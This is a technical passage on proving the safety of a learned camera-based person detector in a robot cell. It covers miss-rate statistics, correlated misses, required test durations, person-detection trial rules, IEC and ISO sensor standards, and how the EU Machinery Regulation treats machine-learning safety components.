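A test score can support a claim to a performance level only after it is converted into dangerous failures per hour. Kurzidem and colleagues try to do this with a nine-frame calculation, starting from a detector that missed about one person in four on deliberately hard images. The calculation mixes up two units, which is easy to correct, but it also assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, which is harder to correct.

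### From frames to hours

With ten entries an hour and independent misses, nine frames give 4.1 dangerous misses in 100,000 hours, which is only PL a. Ten frames fall just short of PL b, and eleven reach it. With a hundred entries an hour, reaching PL b would take twelve. So if independence held, correcting the unit would require only two or three more frames.

A failure limit per use would suit a detector better than a limit per hour. In a discussion of image classifiers, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) explains that IEC's scale has a per-use limit only for functions that seldom have to act.

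Waiting for more frames also increases the protective separation distance. At the speeds used earlier, waiting for nine frames adds 0.78 metres at 30 frames a second (0.3 seconds) and 2.34 metres at ten frames a second (0.9 seconds). Most stops would come sooner, because the arm can stop at the first frame that shows a person, but the separation distance must be calculated with the longest delay.

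The calculation covers only the moment of entry. Suppose each of the ten people stays in the zone for a minute, and the arm restarts by itself after nine consecutive frames with no person detected. The camera then takes 18,000 frames an hour with somebody in the zone, and a run of nine misses could begin at almost any of them. Even with independent misses, the arm would restart beside a person about once every 18 hours unless it required a manual reset.

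### Misses that come in runs

Two very different detectors can have the same miss rate of one in four. One misses each person in a random quarter of frames. The other never detects a quarter of the people and always detects the rest. After nine frames, the first has yet to detect about 4 people in every million, and the second has yet to detect 250,000. A miss rate per image doesn't show which of the two a real detector resembles more.

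Even a rare blind spot can put a detector far above the permitted failure rate. If one entry in 1,000 shows a pose that the detector never recognises, ten entries an hour lead to an average of 0.01 dangerous misses an hour, a thousand times the PL b limit. Adding frames doesn't reduce this rate as long as the person keeps the pose.

Whether errors repeat depends on what causes them. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for automated driving, gives the example of a system that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can count as independent, but errors caused by the car's reflective paint continue for as long as the car is in view. In the sorting cell, errors caused by noise in the camera sensor can likewise count as independent, while those caused by a bent back or a bulky suit persist.

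*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) models such runs by giving each object a hidden property, "detectable", that changes only now and then. In a simple version of this model, suppose the Fraunhofer detector misses a person in 25% of frames overall, but in 90% of frames that follow a miss. The chance of nine misses in a row is then 11%, compared with 4 in a million if misses were independent. The chance of an unbroken run of misses would fall below one in a million only at 120 frames. At 30 frames a second, that is four seconds, in which a person walks 6.4 metres.

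In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) measured something close to this. They placed simulated stationary robots in outdoor video of pedestrians and checked every 0.4 seconds whether a camera-based rule would have stopped each robot. In one scene, their best method of locating people missed 57% of the dangerous moments. It missed 45% of events entirely, so the robot would not have stopped at any point while the pedestrian was too close. Events lasted 2.8 checks on average. If misses had been independent, the method would have missed about 20% of events of equal length, and somewhat more if their lengths varied. The misses were evidently related even though the checks were 0.4 seconds apart, which is longer than the nine Fraunhofer frames would take at 30 frames a second.

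The detector in that study was an off-the-shelf model that performed poorly on views from above, so its miss rates are little evidence of how a purpose-built one would perform. Taiwo and Ekechi's method of handling data is more widely useful. They never treat frames as independent, and they calculate uncertainty by resampling ten-second blocks of video.

Long gaps in detection also lead to collisions. In the driving simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the longest gap affected collisions much more than the detection rate did. Detecting the car in front more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. For the sorting cell, the useful figure is therefore the share of entries in which the detector fails to report the person within its permitted reaction time.

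Counting whole entries also avoids having to assume that images are independent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while they taxi. The system is allowed to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. It examines twelve images and must detect the sign in at least six, so if the images are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of them. Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent test images would be enough to check a figure of this kind. Testing whole approaches to a sign instead would take about 15,000 without a failure, and the result would hold however the misses were spread over the images.

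### How long a failure-free test has to last

Suppose that a detector makes dangerous misses at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). If testers see no miss in T hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. Since e⁻³ is about 5%, this gives

λ < 3/T

The table applies this rule to the upper limit of each performance level. The third column assumes ten entries an hour, and the last assumes that testers stage an entry every ten seconds, day and night.

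| Performance level | Non-stop operation without a miss | Entries without a miss | Duration with staged entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.4 years | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| b | 34 years | 3 million | 1 year |
| c | 114 years | 10 million | 3 years |
| d | 342 years | 30 million | 10 years |
| e | 3,420 years | 300 million | 95 years |

These are the shortest possible tests, because they assume the detector misses no one. If it misses one person, the test for PL b grows from 34 years to 54.

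In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about software for aircraft and similar systems. They calculated that testing for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Their conclusion applies to what they call ultrareliability, meaning fewer than one failure in 10 million hours, though people often cite the paper as proof that testing can't establish software reliability. Of the five performance levels, only PL e is that demanding. PL b allows a failure rate a hundred times higher, and a determined manufacturer could test for it.

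Butler and Finelli also discuss shorter tests for systems that receive few inputs. Staged entries save time in this way, because an arm that faces ten entries an hour in service can face 360 in a test. Butler and Finelli warn that testers also have to decide whether each output was correct, which may take longer than the trial itself. This is fairly easy for staged entries, because testers know when they sent somebody in. Getting enough variety is harder. Three million entries by the same five people in the same overalls would give testers little evidence of how the arm would respond to a sixth person.

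After engineers fix a weakness, testing has to start again, because the earlier evidence belongs to the old version of the detector. Engineers have tried to avoid this with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures they have found and fixed. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from one program in which removing three bugs cut the failure rate to 0.26% per input, and removing three more cut it only to 0.08%. The frequent bugs appear first, and each later one takes longer to find. Fraunhofer's loop of testing and repair will probably have the same problem. A worker tying a shoe appears early in testing, but a pose that occurs once in 100,000 entries may not appear at all.

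A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than it seems. If testers start by considering every failure rate equally likely, a detector that has run for ten years without a miss has only an even chance of running for another ten without one. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only claims of "relatively modest" reliability levels can be scientifically justified.

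### The trials in GS-BAU-71

Existing test rules for person detectors require far fewer trials. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (GS-BAU-71, 2026) apply to cameras that warn of people near construction and farm machines. A test person stands or kneels at set positions around a stationary machine, with and without a helmet and high-visibility vest. In some trials, a pillar or board hides about a third of the body. The minimum numbers are as follows.

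| Part of the test | Positions | Poses at each | Sets of clothing | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, at the shortest distance | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| In the open, elsewhere | 17 | 2 | 2 | 68 |
| Partly hidden | 10 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| Total | | | | 146 |

The system has to detect the person in every trial. If the trials were a random sample of real encounters, passing all 146 would show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 2% of people. (The wording allows between 94 and 206 trials, which would put that limit between 3.1% and 1.4%.) At ten entries an hour, a 2% miss rate means one missed person every five hours. A detector that misses one person in 200 would pass the test almost half the time.

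But a test like this is very good at finding a pose that a detector never recognises, as long as the pose is on the test's list. If a detector never recognises people who kneel with their backs to it, one trial in that pose is enough to reveal the weakness. At each of the 17 positions in the open that are not closest to the machine, the testers choose two of six poses at random, so the chance that they never choose a particular pose is about one in 1,000. The list does not include lying down, bending over or carrying a large box.

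The rules also require testers to cover the sensor before each trial and then uncover it, so that the system can't rely on having tracked the person into position. Machine builders could adopt this for a robot cell, where somebody may already be inside when the system restarts. GS-BAU-71 permits a detection time of up to 300 milliseconds and lets testers take the figure from the manufacturer's documents, but for a protective stop they would have to measure it.

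### Does a miss belong in the hourly rate?

Some safety engineers would object to calculating an hourly rate of misses at all. A trained network that no longer learns gives the same output for the same image every time, so a miss is a systematic failure, which ISO 13849-1 handles through measures in design and development. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that the hourly figure comes from the architecture, the components' mean time to dangerous failure, the share of failures that diagnostics catch, and the protection against common causes. The calculation can include a relay's mean time to failure, but it has no input for a network that works exactly as built and still overlooks a crouching worker.

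Pai explains that the assurance guidelines for conventional aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call for a more rigorous process where a failure would do more harm. Butler and Finelli say that software errors occur at random because the world supplies a program's inputs at random, even though the program itself doesn't wear out and is simply correct or incorrect. Pai applies the same reasoning to learned components, where the probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs that the model gets wrong. Pai expects aviation to require this figure in addition to a rigorous process.

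Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a figure for software reliability helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Such a figure is possible in only some cases, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

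The case for counting misses is stronger for a person detector than for ordinary software. Developers of a safety controller try to remove every error they find, and would not normally ship a controller they knew would fail to stop the arm in one case out of 1,000. A learned detector always misses some people, and its developers know this. If its hardware fails dangerously 5 times in 10 million hours and its network misses one entry in 1,000, a calculation that covers only the hardware gives PL d. At ten entries an hour, the misses are 20,000 times as frequent as the hardware failures.

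The people who would keep misses out of the calculation are right, though, that a relay's failure rate carries over fairly well from one factory to another, while a miss rate depends on who walks in, what they wear and where the cameras hang. Adding the two figures hides that difference, so it is better to state the miss rate per entry separately, with the conditions and the highest number of entries per hour for which it holds, and still to require a rigorous development process.

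In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses cameras to locate a person's joints and predicts a region that each joint should stay within until the robot could stop. They report fewer than 9.5 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, with 99.999% confidence. This is just inside the range for PL d, but such a figure can leave out a lot.

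To reach this figure, they first counted how often a joint left its predicted region in recorded movements. They reduced the sample size because successive predictions share 49 of their 50 input poses. The nine-frame calculation lacks this correction. They then replayed the 436 failed predictions at random places around a simulated robot, 265 billion times in total, and found four contacts.

The billions of replays make the geometry very precise, but they add no new human behaviour. All the test movements came from one person in a public dataset. Thumm and colleagues also assume that a single person is present throughout, and they defer the case of people entering or leaving to future work. The figure therefore doesn't cover someone who walks in undetected, which is the main danger in the sorting cell. They call their result necessary but not sufficient for PL d, pointing out that their system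 has only one channel and that the standard also requires diagnostics and measures against systematic faults.

### Adding a second channel

If two detectors miss people independently, their miss rates multiply, so modest tests of each can support a claim that both will rarely miss the same person. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested for independence in ordinary software. Separate developers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Each version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, but versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

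Learned detectors have the same problem. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five different detectors on images from a driving simulator. A single detector made errors on 19% of objects, counting false detections as well as misses. All five were wrong together on 4.4%. If their errors had been independent, with each detector wrong on about a fifth of objects, all five would have been wrong together on only 0.03%. One detector with five cameras was less effective, with 9.7% of errors common to all views, but the cameras were in a row only 1.2 metres wide. Fraunhofer's cameras view the scene from different angles and should do better.

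How often two networks make the same errors also depends on which networks are paired. In the same study, two closely related networks shared errors on 15.6% of objects, compared with 7.1% for two with different designs. Using a different kind of sensor can help more, but *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy across cameras, lidar and radar may also fail when one cause affects several sensors, or when software freezes or delays their data before the system combines it.

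Fraunhofer's motion detector works on a different principle from the network, but the two may share a weakness. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examined several pedestrian detectors trained on street scenes, and all missed people more often when their legs were together than apart. People often stand that way while waiting, and the motion detector cannot detect someone who is standing still.

Testers don't have to assume that the two channels fail independently. The chance that both miss a person is the chance that the network misses them multiplied by the chance that the motion detector then misses them too. If each figure is at most one in 1,000, both channels miss at most one entry in a million, which at ten entries an hour is the limit for PL b. Each figure needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, so 6,000 trials seem to replace 3 million, though with slightly less confidence because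 either bound could be wrong.

The second set of trials is the difficult one because it requires 3,000 people whom the network misses. If the network misses one person in 1,000, collecting them from ordinary traffic takes 3 million entries, so testers save nothing. Staging the misses takes fewer entries, but testers can only do this for causes they already know about, such as workers tying their shoes or carrying boxes.

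### Staged conditions and field data

Staging works the same way for a single detector. Suppose one entry in 200 is by somebody crouching. If the detector passes all 3,000 crouching trials, it probably misses no more than one crouching person in 1,000, so crouching adds at most 5 misses per million entries. Showing this with ordinary traffic would take 600,000 entries. The calculation requires measuring how often people crouch, and the crouching trials have to vary in the same ways as real crouching.

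Field data can reveal conditions that nobody thought of. A factory could run the learned detector alongside a conventional protective device that stops the arm, without relying on the detector for safety, and compare their records. The comparison is essential because most misses injure nobody and would otherwise go unrecorded. A cell that operates for 4,000 hours a year with ten entries an hour supplies 40,000 entries. Seventy-five such cells would supply the 3 million entries needed for PL b in a year, and PL d would take 750 cells.

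The second device reveals only the misses it can detect itself. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that could help find others. It compares a detector's internal features with those of a large pretrained vision model and flags images where the two diverge, because the detector may have missed someone there. The monitor is designed for use during operation, but a team could also use it to choose which of several million stored images a person should check.

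Even 3 million entries may come from a small number of people. If 20 different workers use each of the 75 cells, the data cover 1,500 people. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a build, mobility aid or way of dressing that the detector never recognises. There is a 22% chance that none of the 1,500 is such a person, in which case a year of data would show no failures. The first such worker to join a factory would then be at risk at every entry. A claim based on field data should therefore state how many different people and sites it covers, as well as how many entries.

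## How far have the standards for safety sensors come?

An assessor needs a standard for judging a detector's test results. For conventional sensors that protect people, this is usually IEC 61496, a series from the International Electrotechnical Commission that covers light curtains, laser scanners and some camera systems. The series is a poor fit for learned person detectors because it defines detection by how a sensor responds to test objects with known shapes and optical properties.

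### Test pieces in IEC 61496

The part on stereo cameras, IEC TS 61496-4-3 (2022), covers the devices most similar to the cameras in the sorting cell. A stereo device compares images from different viewpoints, calculates distances and reports any object in a set volume. Testers check it with test pieces that represent parts of the body.

| Part to detect | Test piece |
|---|---|
| Finger | Cylinder 14 mm in diameter |
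| Hand | Cone that widens from 20 to 40 mm over a length of 160 mm |
| Arm | Cone that widens from 40 to 55 mm, then a cylinder, 440 mm long in all |
| Leg | Cone that widens from 50 to 117 mm over a length of 1 m |
| Whole body | Sphere up to 200 mm in diameter on a thin rod |

The standard specifies black, grey, white and retro-reflective surfaces for these test pieces because a stereo camera may fail to detect an object that blends into the background. For laser scanners, IEC (2025) likewise specifies test-piece shapes and minimum reflectivities.

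A good person detector would probably fail such a test, because its developers trained it to report people, not black balls on sticks. They could add balls to the training data so that it passes, but passing wouldn't show whether the detector recognises a worker tying a shoe.

The stereo device must detect each test piece with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which allows about one miss in 3.4 million. If errors in measured position follow a normal distribution, an error of more than five standard deviations in the dangerous direction has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The manufacturer therefore specifies a tolerance zone five standard deviations deep around the detection zone, plus an allowance for systematic errors. With a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the random part is 10 centimetres. Under the same assumption, manufacturers can support the detection figure without millions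 of trials, because about a thousand independent measurements are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within 5%.

This method does not work for a learned detector, whose most dangerous error is to miss a person entirely. Making the zone 10 centimetres deeper does not protect a worker whom the detector does not recognise at any distance. Showing the same probability by trials alone would take about 10 million trials without a miss.

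IEC does not claim that the series covers learned classification. The stereo part excludes "complex classification or differentiation" of detected objects, as does the part on cameras that monitor a reference pattern (IEC, 2022). The stereo part also excludes moving installations, such as a camera on a mobile robot, and states that colour images and changing backgrounds may require additional tests. The Fraunhofer system uses colour images, and its background changes whenever a cart drives past.

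The working group behind the stereo part was cautious even about devices that only measure distance. The first edition of the part, in 2015, required an independent expert review, while the current edition only recommends one. Both editions record the group's view that such a device is unsuitable for safety if nobody can establish a high level of confidence in it. Where the stereo part lacks a necessary provision, manufacturers have to use IEC 62998.

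### IEC 62998 and sensors that classify

IEC TS 62998-1 (2019) covers sensors of any type that protect people. Makers of driverless vehicles and service robots wanted to use radar, ultrasound, sensors that classify objects, and combinations of sensors. General functional safety standards allowed all of these but gave too little guidance on whether a sensor would detect its object in difficult conditions. The new document covers distinguishing people from other objects by classification, which is the person detector's task.

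The document is a technical specification, which IEC publishes when a subject is still developing or experts cannot yet agree on a full standard. It emphasizes systematic capability, a scale from SC 1 to SC 4 taken from IEC 61508. SC 2, for example, means that a component's protection against systematic faults meets SIL 2 if users follow its safety manual. This emphasis suits a learned detector because its misses are mostly systematic.

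However, the specification counts a loss of detection only within the manufacturer's stated limits of use. If the manufacturer of the sorting cell's detector excluded people who bend down, missing the worker with the untied shoe would not count as a loss of detection. The cell's builder would then need another safeguard for that worker. An assessor should therefore read the limits of use as closely as the test results.

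A designer first uses the risk analysis to determine which performance class the sensor needs. These classes correspond to the existing PL and SIL scales. The manufacturer then defines the objects to detect, their physical properties and the environmental influences on the sensor, and supports the claimed detection capability with analysis and tests. The specification also sets separate simulation measures for simple and complex sensors, and requires developers to verify the simulation models.

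One of its tables limits how often environmental interference may cause a dangerous loss of detection, and an annex lists the demand rates behind such limits. So IEC already links a sensor's failure to detect people to how often people approach, at least when the cause is something like glare or dirt. This supports the engineers who want to count misses. But a person's bent back isn't an environmental influence in the ordinary sense, so it isn't obvious from the table how to count the misses that matter most for a learned detector.

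The specification lets a sensor report its confidence in a measurement or a decision, and it sets minimum probabilities for both. For a measured distance, the minimum applies to the coverage probability, which is the chance that the true distance lies within the stated uncertainty. For a decision such as "nobody present", it applies to the probability that the decision is right. A neural network's confidence score isn't automatically such a probability. A score of 0.99 means 99% only if someone has checked that the scores match actual outcomes, and they may stop matching when the lighting or the clothing changes.

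Integrators may also combine several sensors, which IEC calls fusion. They must then determine the limits of use, detection capability, response time and performance class of the combination, and validate it as a system. A table gives the highest performance class that two sensors can reach together. Under these rules, Fraunhofer's team would have to state how its two detectors work together when a cart passes. *WG 14*, IEC's page on the responsible working group, lists a separate technical report, Part 2 (2020), with worked examples of fusion and of the information users need.

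IEC 62998 covers a wider range of people and objects than the factory standards, which matters for training data. It notes that a sensor in a public place may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands as well as people, and an annex gives children's body measurements. A factory detector seldom needs to detect children, but it may well encounter a worker with a walking stick.

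The specification does not cover "proven in use" arguments, in which a manufacturer relies on a component's service record. A team could still use field data from 75 robot cells to check its detector, but it would have to consult IEC 61508 for rules on basing a safety claim on a clean record.

### What Part 3 says about algorithms

IEC published Part 3 in August 2023 because the first assessments under Part 1 showed that manufacturers needed more help with sensor technologies and algorithms. Part 3 explicitly covers machine learning. It defines "machine learning model" and "training data", and has separate flowcharts for algorithms based on requirements and algorithms based on training data. Developers of a person detector would follow the second flowchart.

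The document defines a model very broadly, giving as its example the straight line y = 3 + 7x, which has two fitted numbers, whereas a vision network has millions. The chapter on algorithms follows an algorithm through development, integration and maintenance. It is short compared with EASA's W-shaped process, taking up about ten of the document's 51 pages, and it also covers conventional signal processing, such as finding peaks in a sensor signal.

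Part 3 also notes that manufacturers and integrators may get algorithms, or tools that generate them, from cloud services. In the sorting cell, the builder might buy a certified depth camera and add a network from another supplier. The camera's certificate would not cover whether the network recognises people.

Much of the document describes people by their physical properties. For a sensor that uses visible light, designers have to consider at least an object's geometry, location, speed, acceleration and material. The document represents material by its reflectivity, and an annex gives ranges for skin, clothes and whole bodies. Reflectivity is crucial for a laser scanner, which detects objects by the light they reflect. But it explains little about the Fraunhofer detector's misses, which came from unusual poses and bodies hidden from view. "Geometry" could include pose, but a developer would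 still have to decide which poses to test.

IEC 62998 covers machine learning, though mostly as guidance. Machinery standards neither forbid a learned sensor nor specify what its training data must contain.

### The conversion into a full standard

IEC is turning Part 1 into an international standard. It circulated a draft for voting on 6 February 2026, and the vote closed on 1 May. Serbia's standards institute lists the project as approved on 15 May to proceed to a final draft, expected on 26 February 2027. A Slovenian catalogue gives 5 September 2027 as the planned publication date. The current draft may still change and carries a warning not to use it for reference, so as of December 2026 the 2019 specification is still the version to cite.

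The draft lists six significant changes, and none of them mentions machine learning. They include requirements on radiation hazards and security vulnerabilities, and an option to consider practical use when setting the required performance class. Another change adds rules on "models", meaning simulations and descriptive models that support design, testing and operation, not trained networks.

Some other changes in the draft matter more to developers of learned detectors. The 2019 text applies only where product standards such as IEC 61496 are missing or incomplete, whereas the draft applies whenever sensors protect people. The draft also makes Part 3 a normative reference, so any passage of Part 3 that it invokes becomes a requirement. The guidance on training data may still not be binding, because the list of changes mentions Part 3 only in connection with other objects near the person.

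IEC has also dropped a note from the definition of failure. The note, present in 2019, excluded items consisting only of software. It never clearly excluded a person detector, which includes cameras and a computer, but dropping it removes one argument for not counting a network's misses as failures.

### IEC 62046 and devices without a product standard

After choosing a sensor, a builder must still decide whether it suits the machine and where to put it. The second edition of IEC 62046, published in July 2026, covers this step. It adds information on vision and radar systems, but its requirements apply only to devices under IEC 61496 and to pressure-sensitive mats and floors. It lists the sensor documents IEC TS 62998-1 and Part 3 only in its bibliography.

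For other sensing technologies, the introduction says that their suitability as the sole means of protection "is unknown" until a product-specific safety standard is published, and that users should select such devices only after adequate research. It also warns that a PL or SIL isn't enough to show that a device is suitable, because that depends on the sensing method, the environment and how the device behaves when something fails. For example, a learned detector running on a PL d computer could still be unsuitable for the robot cell.

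Publication of the new IEC 62998-1 may not settle whether learned detectors are suitable. The draft describes itself as a "generic product standard", while IEC 62046 calls for a product-specific one. A strict assessor could conclude that their suitability is still unknown even after 2027, while a more lenient one could accept the generic standard together with good test evidence. In the meantime, a detector that works alongside a conventional safety sensor is easier to defend than one that works alone.

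### General AI documents

ISO and IEC are writing TS 22440, the follow-up to TR 5469, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, like the person detector; a conventional safety function that keeps an AI system safe, like the safety controller that can override the policy; and AI that engineers use to design or verify safety functions. The series would thus cover both sides of the partition in the sorting cell.

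The series applies to all types of AI and includes details on machine learning, according to BSI, the British standards body. AI experts and functional safety experts are writing it together. BSI also provides the original proposal, which says that existing general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, making AI hard for industries to adopt.

Developers can't yet rely on ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence*, because it hasn't been published. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and DIN lists Parts 1 and 2 as projects. Once published, TS 22440 will supplement the functional safety standards, so a developer would still need ISO 13849-1 for the performance level and a sensor standard for the detection capability.

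ISO (2021) explains how to consider machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, but it expressly excludes safety systems with AI, including safety-related sensors.

The Fraunhofer team took its lifecycle from ISO/PAS 8800, which applies only to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024). The specification focuses on machine learning and describes properties that developers can use to argue that a system is free from unreasonable risk. A 2024 draft has chapters on deriving safety requirements, choosing architectural measures and managing data, which a robot builder can use with little change.

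A robot builder can borrow this method but can't claim conformity, because a robot cell is outside the document's scope. The method also assumes that developers know what counts as unreasonable risk for a vehicle, and it provides no conversion to a performance level for machines. ISO has marked the document for revision, with a status date of 10 February 2026. In the new ISO 8800 series, Part 1 will define the vocabulary and Part 2 will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts may cover methods such as machine learning. These projects still concern road vehicles. A safety case that borrows from the 2024 document should name the edition and explain each step in its own words, because ISO is replacing that text.

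### A published test for person detectors

Developers can find practical tests with people in DGUV Test's GS-BAU-71, in force since 1 February 2026. It applies to visual systems on mobile machinery that distinguish people from objects by their shape. BG BAU, the accident insurer for Germany's construction industry, requires a positive assessment before it grants a work safety award.

The 146 trials counted earlier were only those with people. The principles also include at least 20 trials with a cylinder 40 to 50 centimetres wide and 80 to 100 centimetres tall. Testers put it in each of ten positions twice, once covered in a high-visibility colour and once not. The system must never report the cylinder as a person. A conventional sensor that reacts to any object would fail this test, and a good person detector would probably fail the test with the ball on a stick.

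Passing 20 trials is weak evidence that nuisance stops will be rare. If the trials were a random sample, they would show with 95% confidence only that the system mistakes no more than 14% of such objects for people. At that rate, a cell that 30 carts pass every hour could have about four unnecessary stops an hour. The rate for carts could also differ, because a cart looks quite different from a plain cylinder.

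The area to monitor begins a metre from the machine and extends to 10 metres from the sensor. Test persons are between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall and wear everyday clothing. The light may range from 50 lux, as in a dim room, to 80,000 lux, as in bright daylight. Testers also take samples under artificial light and with the sensor mounted high or low. The driver must be able to tell when detection has stopped working, and the manufacturer must state the system's operating limits. These requirements are sensible for a factory detector too.

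The machine stands still throughout the test, so the trials don't cover motion blur, vibration or a changing background. They also exclude heavy rain, dust, fog and smoke, all of which can occur on building sites. Most importantly, the system only warns the driver. No trial checks whether a machine stops in time, and the principles don't convert the results into a performance level. A driver could also miss the warning. A detector wired to an automatic stop would avoid that risk, but it would need much stronger evidence because there would be no driver to notice the people it overlooks.

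A retrained detector needs all the trials with people again, since a version that detects kneeling people better may detect standing people worse. But when a manufacturer modifies a product that has already passed, DGUV Test may examine only the differences, which is reasonable for a new bracket or loudspeaker but not for a retrained detector. GS-BAU-71 at least requires the software version to be identifiable, so that an inspector can check whether a machine runs the version that passed.

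### What a developer can cite in December 2026

The table lists the evidence an assessor might ask for if the sorting cell relied on a learned detector. The last column shows what published machinery standards appear to lack.

| Evidence | Text to cite | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of cameras, computers and wiring | ISO 13849-1, IEC 61508 | None specific to learning |
| Separation distance | ISO 13855, ISO 10218-2 | An intrusion distance for a detector with no fixed minimum object size |
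| Operating conditions | IEC TS 62998-1 | A standard list of poses, clothing and carried loads |
| Training data and model development | IEC TS 62998-3 as guidance; ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS as borrowed methods | Binding requirements for learned sensors on machines |
| Permitted rate of wrong decisions | IEC TS 62998-1 | An accepted way to demonstrate it when misses come in runs |
| Combination of two detectors | IEC TS 62998-1 | A way to judge the effect of shared training data |
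| Trials with people | GS-BAU-71, borrowed from mobile machinery | A test for detectors that stop a machine |
| Suitability as the only safeguard | None; IEC 62046 calls it unknown | A product standard for learned person detectors |

Developers could run the missing trials with people fairly soon. They could start from GS-BAU-71, keep its rule of covering the sensor before each trial, and add people who bend, crawl, lie down or carry boxes. They would run the trials with the arm moving and use an outside camera to measure how long the arm takes to stop. The number of trials would depend on the required miss rate and would be far more than 146.

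Until a standards body adopts such a test, the manufacturer and the assessor have to agree on one themselves. They should set the poses, the number of different people and the pass mark before the first trial. Otherwise the manufacturer could leave out situations where the detector is known to fail.

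## What does the law ask of a learned safety function?

A manufacturer has to agree on tests with an outside assessor only if the law requires one. European Union law doesn't require one for most machines, so the manufacturer checks the machine, declares that it meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE mark. Learned safety functions are among the few exceptions, though experts disagree about which ones the exception covers.

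The rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and applies directly in every member state. It covers companies that sell robot cells and factories that build them for their own use. It excludes machines built for temporary research use in a laboratory, so it probably doesn't cover the Fraunhofer prototype.

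### Three routes to the CE mark

Annex I of the Regulation lists products that need special treatment. If a machine isn't on the list, its manufacturer can declare that it conforms to the law. Part B of the list includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", such as light curtains and laser scanners. Their makers can also declare conformity themselves, but only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant legal requirement. These are European standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a product built to such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

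A product in Part A always needs a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products before sale. It either examines the design, approves the manufacturer's whole quality system or checks each unit. Two of the six entries in Part A concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...". The other covers machines with such a system built in, "in respect only of those systems".

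If the sorting cell's detector belongs in Part A, the notified body examines the detection system, not the whole cell. The builder can also buy a detector that has already passed assessment. According to recital 54, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, building an assessed component into a machine should not by itself require another third-party assessment.

### A policy with no safety duty

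Both entries apply only to systems that ensure safety functions. Under the European Union's definition, a safety function must serve a protective measure. An end-to-end policy that only sorts parts does not, so Part A does not cover it, however large or opaque it is. Separating the safety layer from the policy therefore has a legal effect as well as a technical one.

The builder can lose this advantage by relying on the policy for safety. If the risk assessment allows a smaller stopping zone because the policy slows the arm near people, the policy is part of a protective measure. The builder may then have to submit a network with billions of weights to a notified body, which has no accepted method for assessing it.

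The rest of the Regulation still applies to a policy that stays out of Part A. The essential health and safety requirements in Annex III apply to the whole machine. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and nothing the machine is holding may fall or fly out. The builder's risk assessment has to show how the cell meets these requirements even though nobody can certify the policy.

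Replacing the policy can also have legal consequences. According to recital 32, the risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. A manufacturer who plans weekly updates, with fixed limits on speed and on demands per hour, can include them from the start. But if the factory installs a faster policy from another supplier and then has to add a second detector and modify the safety control system to deal with the increased risk, it has made a "substantial modification". The factory then takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected parts and has to assess their conformity again.

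### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The detector in the sorting cell stops learning before it is installed. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and it is unclear whether a network that no longer learns has any.

On the narrow reading, only a system that keeps learning in service counts as self-evolving. Much of the wording supports this. Part A mentions both self-evolving behaviour and machine learning, and the first phrase would add nothing if every trained model were self-evolving. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats the two as separate properties. Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can no longer learn. Annex III requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of self-evolving behaviour over a product's life, which makes little sense for a model that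 never changes.

On the broad reading, the network's behaviour evolved during training. Recital 54 justifies third-party assessment by characteristics such as data dependency and opacity, and a frozen network has both. The exemption in recital 55 also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", whereas a network learns to recognise a crouching worker from data.

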